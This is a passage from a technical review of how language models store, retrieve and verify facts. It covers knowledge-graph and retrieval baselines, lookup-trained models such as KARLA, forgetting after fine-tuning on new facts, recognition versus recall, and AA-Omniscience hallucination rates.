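One question was which play was the original basis for Bernstein's *Symphonic Dances*. The model linked the dances to *West Side Story* from memory, and the search then supplied the link from *West Side Story* to *Romeo and Juliet*.

The table gives accuracy with Llama-4-Scout. Most questions in CWQ and HotpotQA require several facts, while each SimpleQA question requires a single fact that is hard to recall.

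| Method | CWQ | HotpotQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, with written reasoning | 64.4 | 45.3 | 11.7 |
| Graph built from memory | 68.1 | 48.3 | 14.1 |
| Text retrieval | 61.5 | 48.3 | 16.6 |
| ToG, existing knowledge graph | 66.0 | 48.6 | 10.7 |
| Graph built from memory and search | 68.7 | 54.8 | 37.1 |

Excluding the combined method, the best method depends on the dataset. On CWQ, text retrieval did worse than memory alone. On HotpotQA, it tied with the graph built from memory and was within a point of ToG. On SimpleQA, it beat both.

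The combined method won on all three, but it could search several times and use Google as well as Wikipedia, while the text-retrieval baseline used only Wikipedia. Its 20-point lead on SimpleQA may therefore come from better searching rather than from the graph. To find out, Wu and colleagues would have to give the text system the same searches and let it keep its findings as sentences.

A model may answer incorrectly even when the graph contains the right fact. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the graphs contained 49.4% of the correct answers on SimpleQA, but the model answered only 23.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 25.3% from memory alone.

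For tracing, the origin of each triple matters more than its format. A triple that the model added from memory looks the same as one from Wikipedia, but it has no source. A system like this would need to label each triple with its origin and keep the passage used for each correction.

### Models trained to look facts up

Another approach is to train a model to rely on an outside store from the start. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, extracted 54.6 million triples from Wikipedia and inserted lookups into the training text. Before a specific fact, such as Napoleon's birthplace, the model learns to write a query with the entity and the relation. A database then returns the value. Training minimizes

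−Σ *m*ₜ log *p*(*x*ₜ | earlier tokens)

where *m*ₜ is 0 for tokens that the database returned and 1 for all others. The model therefore gets no reward for memorizing the returned facts.

A model with 382 million parameters had a FActScore of 31.9% with database lookups and 14.0% without them. Llama 2 7B, about 18 times larger, scored 34.0%. Even with lookups, about two-thirds of the small model's claims lacked support, and the test favored the small model because both its database and the reference material came from Wikipedia.

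Compared with ordinary RAG, the lookup method did better on biographies (23.9% against 20.1%) but worse at completing statements with a missing fact (58.7% against 75.8%). The scores given for the RAG system's underlying model match those of OpenAI's original GPT-2, not the version that Zhao and colleagues trained on the same Wikipedia text. This makes the lookup method's lead on biographies less convincing and its lower score on completing statements more striking.

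Deleting a fact from a database is much easier than removing it from a model's weights. In a test of removing information about particular people, the lookup model lost that information as soon as the entries were deleted, without further training. Methods that changed the weights also damaged knowledge the model was supposed to keep.

*KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) fine-tunes an existing model to query an existing knowledge graph. When the model is about to state a fact, it writes a relation and a subject, and the system inserts the object with a short description. If the graph has no matching fact, the system inserts a failure marker and the model continues from the knowledge in its weights. Software can therefore tell which values came from the graph and which text the model generated. This is stronger evidence of origin than a passage that a checker finds afterward.

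KARLA predicted text better than models fine-tuned on the same text without lookups. Averaged over four model sizes, perplexity (lower is better) fell from 7.03 without lookups to 5.89 with them on general knowledge, and from 4.15 to 3.28 on medicine. These figures exclude the values that lookups returned but include the queries KARLA wrote. When every lookup failed, KARLA's perplexity rose to 7.40 and 4.46, slightly worse than that of the models without lookups.

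The test passages were about entities that didn't appear in the fine-tuning text, so fine-tuning hadn't taught the comparison models the facts they needed. The experiment therefore shows that lookups help with facts outside the fine-tuning text, where an outside store should help most. It doesn't show that looking up a fact works better than having learned it.

A value with a genuine source can still appear in a false sentence, as with GenProve's links, so a verifier has to check the whole claim.

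### What new facts do to old ones

Adding a triple to a graph leaves the other triples unchanged, but training a model on new facts can reduce its accuracy on facts it already knew. In an experiment in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on a mixture of familiar and new facts. Its accuracy on other facts it already knew first rose to 93%, as it learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the researchers left out the new facts, so the new facts caused the loss, not fine-tuning itself.

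*Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites controlled studies that found more hallucinations in both short answers and longer text after training on unfamiliar facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a possible mechanism, in which newly learned answers become more likely even in unrelated contexts. Its remedy is to add a few familiar facts late in training.

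Repeated updates make the problem worse. When a model in Liu and colleagues' experiments learned four sets of 500 invented facts one after another, its recall of the first set fell from 50.9% to 15.7%. In a longer sequence, mixing in material from earlier sets reduced this forgetting. After five more updates, the model kept 84.8% of its original recall of the first set, compared with 19.3% without the mixing. But a developer then has to keep the old material, so the weights no longer completely replace the outside store.

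Training on new facts also affected other abilities. Across five models, scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, fell by 2.5 to 7.1 points, while scores on a set of difficult science questions rose by 1.3 to 7.6 points.

An external store has a similar problem, because each new entry is another wrong result that a search could return. But adding entries doesn't erase the old ones, so a better search can still find them.

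### Facts that a model has learned but can't retrieve

A model has to retrieve facts from its weights, even though the weights have no index. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained two copies of a small model on invented capitals. In the first stage, they trained one copy on a set of facts written only as statements and the other on the same facts written in five forms, including questions and commands. In the second stage, they trained both copies on new facts, using identical statements of the form "The capital of X is Y."

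The table gives the share of the new capitals that each copy could produce.

| Request | First stage: statements only | First stage: five forms |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| "The capital of X:" | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| "X's capital is" | 3.9% | 16.5% |

Both copies of the model had learned the new facts equally well, but one could produce them only when the request resembled the training sentence. Four times as much training on the new facts didn't help. Jang and colleagues then took the internal state just before the answer in a successful request and copied it into a failed one. Accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%, so the weights already contained the facts.

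The five-form copy had learned how to retrieve facts before it learned the facts. First-stage training on currencies worked nearly as well as training on other capitals, and even training on wrong capitals helped considerably. Large commercial models have seen many kinds of questions, so they are unlikely to fail as completely as the first copy did, but a wrong answer to one wording of a question doesn't show that a model lacks the fact.

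A model's recall can also depend on the order in which its training text states a relation. Some of the models that Liu and colleagues trained could name a drug's ingredient at least 97% of the time, but could name the drug for a given condition only 4% to 8% of the time, because no training sentence stated that relation from condition to drug. In a knowledge graph, one triple covers both directions, since a query can start from the drug or from the condition.

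### Recognizing a fact without being able to recall it

A language model can also check a claim from memory, without documents. This requires it to recognize a fact rather than produce it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tracked both abilities while training eight open models on invented facts, such as a made-up drug that cures a made-up disease.

The models learned to recognize true statements and reject false ones before they could produce the answers themselves. Checking an answer takes only a "yes" or "no" rather than a sequence of words. Recognition also declined less than the ability to produce answers when the models were later trained on unrelated facts. Davidson and colleagues also found that recognition came before production in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, using stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024.

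A model may be able to reject a false claim about a fact that it couldn't have stated, which gives some reason to use its memory as a verifier. But updates cause a serious problem. When Davidson and colleagues changed a fact in the training text without saying that the old answer was no longer true, the models began giving the new answer but often continued to accept the old one.

Suppose a model learns that Dr Patel has replaced Dr Rao as director of a clinic. It answers "Dr Patel" when asked who directs the clinic, but "yes" when asked to verify either name. On a set of such claims, half current and half outdated, it would accept every claim, giving a balanced accuracy of 50%. Asking only who the director is would not reveal this problem.

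A verifier with the current page or graph entry in its prompt can reject the mistaken claim that Dr Rao is the current director, if it uses that evidence instead of its memory. A store that lists both directors without dates can cause the same mistake.

### Guessing when the answer isn't there

When a lookup fails, a system can decline to answer or fall back on the knowledge in the model's weights, as KARLA does. Falling back is safe only if the model can tell when it doesn't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guessed on the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

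Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). The firm's October report, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Leading models therefore differ greatly in how suitable they are as a fallback.

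These rates are the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't know the answer to, not among all questions. A model that knows 80 of 100 answers and guesses on half of the rest gives 10 wrong answers. A model that knows only 30 and guesses on 11% of the rest gives about 8. The first model is far more useful overall, but it is much more likely than the second to make up an answer when it doesn't know one.

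### Correct answers without a source

*In-Cell Learning* also shows that a model can give correct answers that can't be traced to the retrieved text. When the 4B model used both its trained-in facts and five results from the chunked index, it answered 92.1% of the questions correctly, but the retrieved text contained the answer for only 79.6% of them. For at least 12.5% of the questions, then, the model gave a correct answer that was not in its prompt.

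Measured only by correct answers, this clearly improves on retrieval alone, which scored 74.9%. But a checker that uses the same retrieved text would flag the extra answers as unsupported, and a user who needs a citation for them would have none. A second search with the answer included in the query could find a supporting sentence for some of them.
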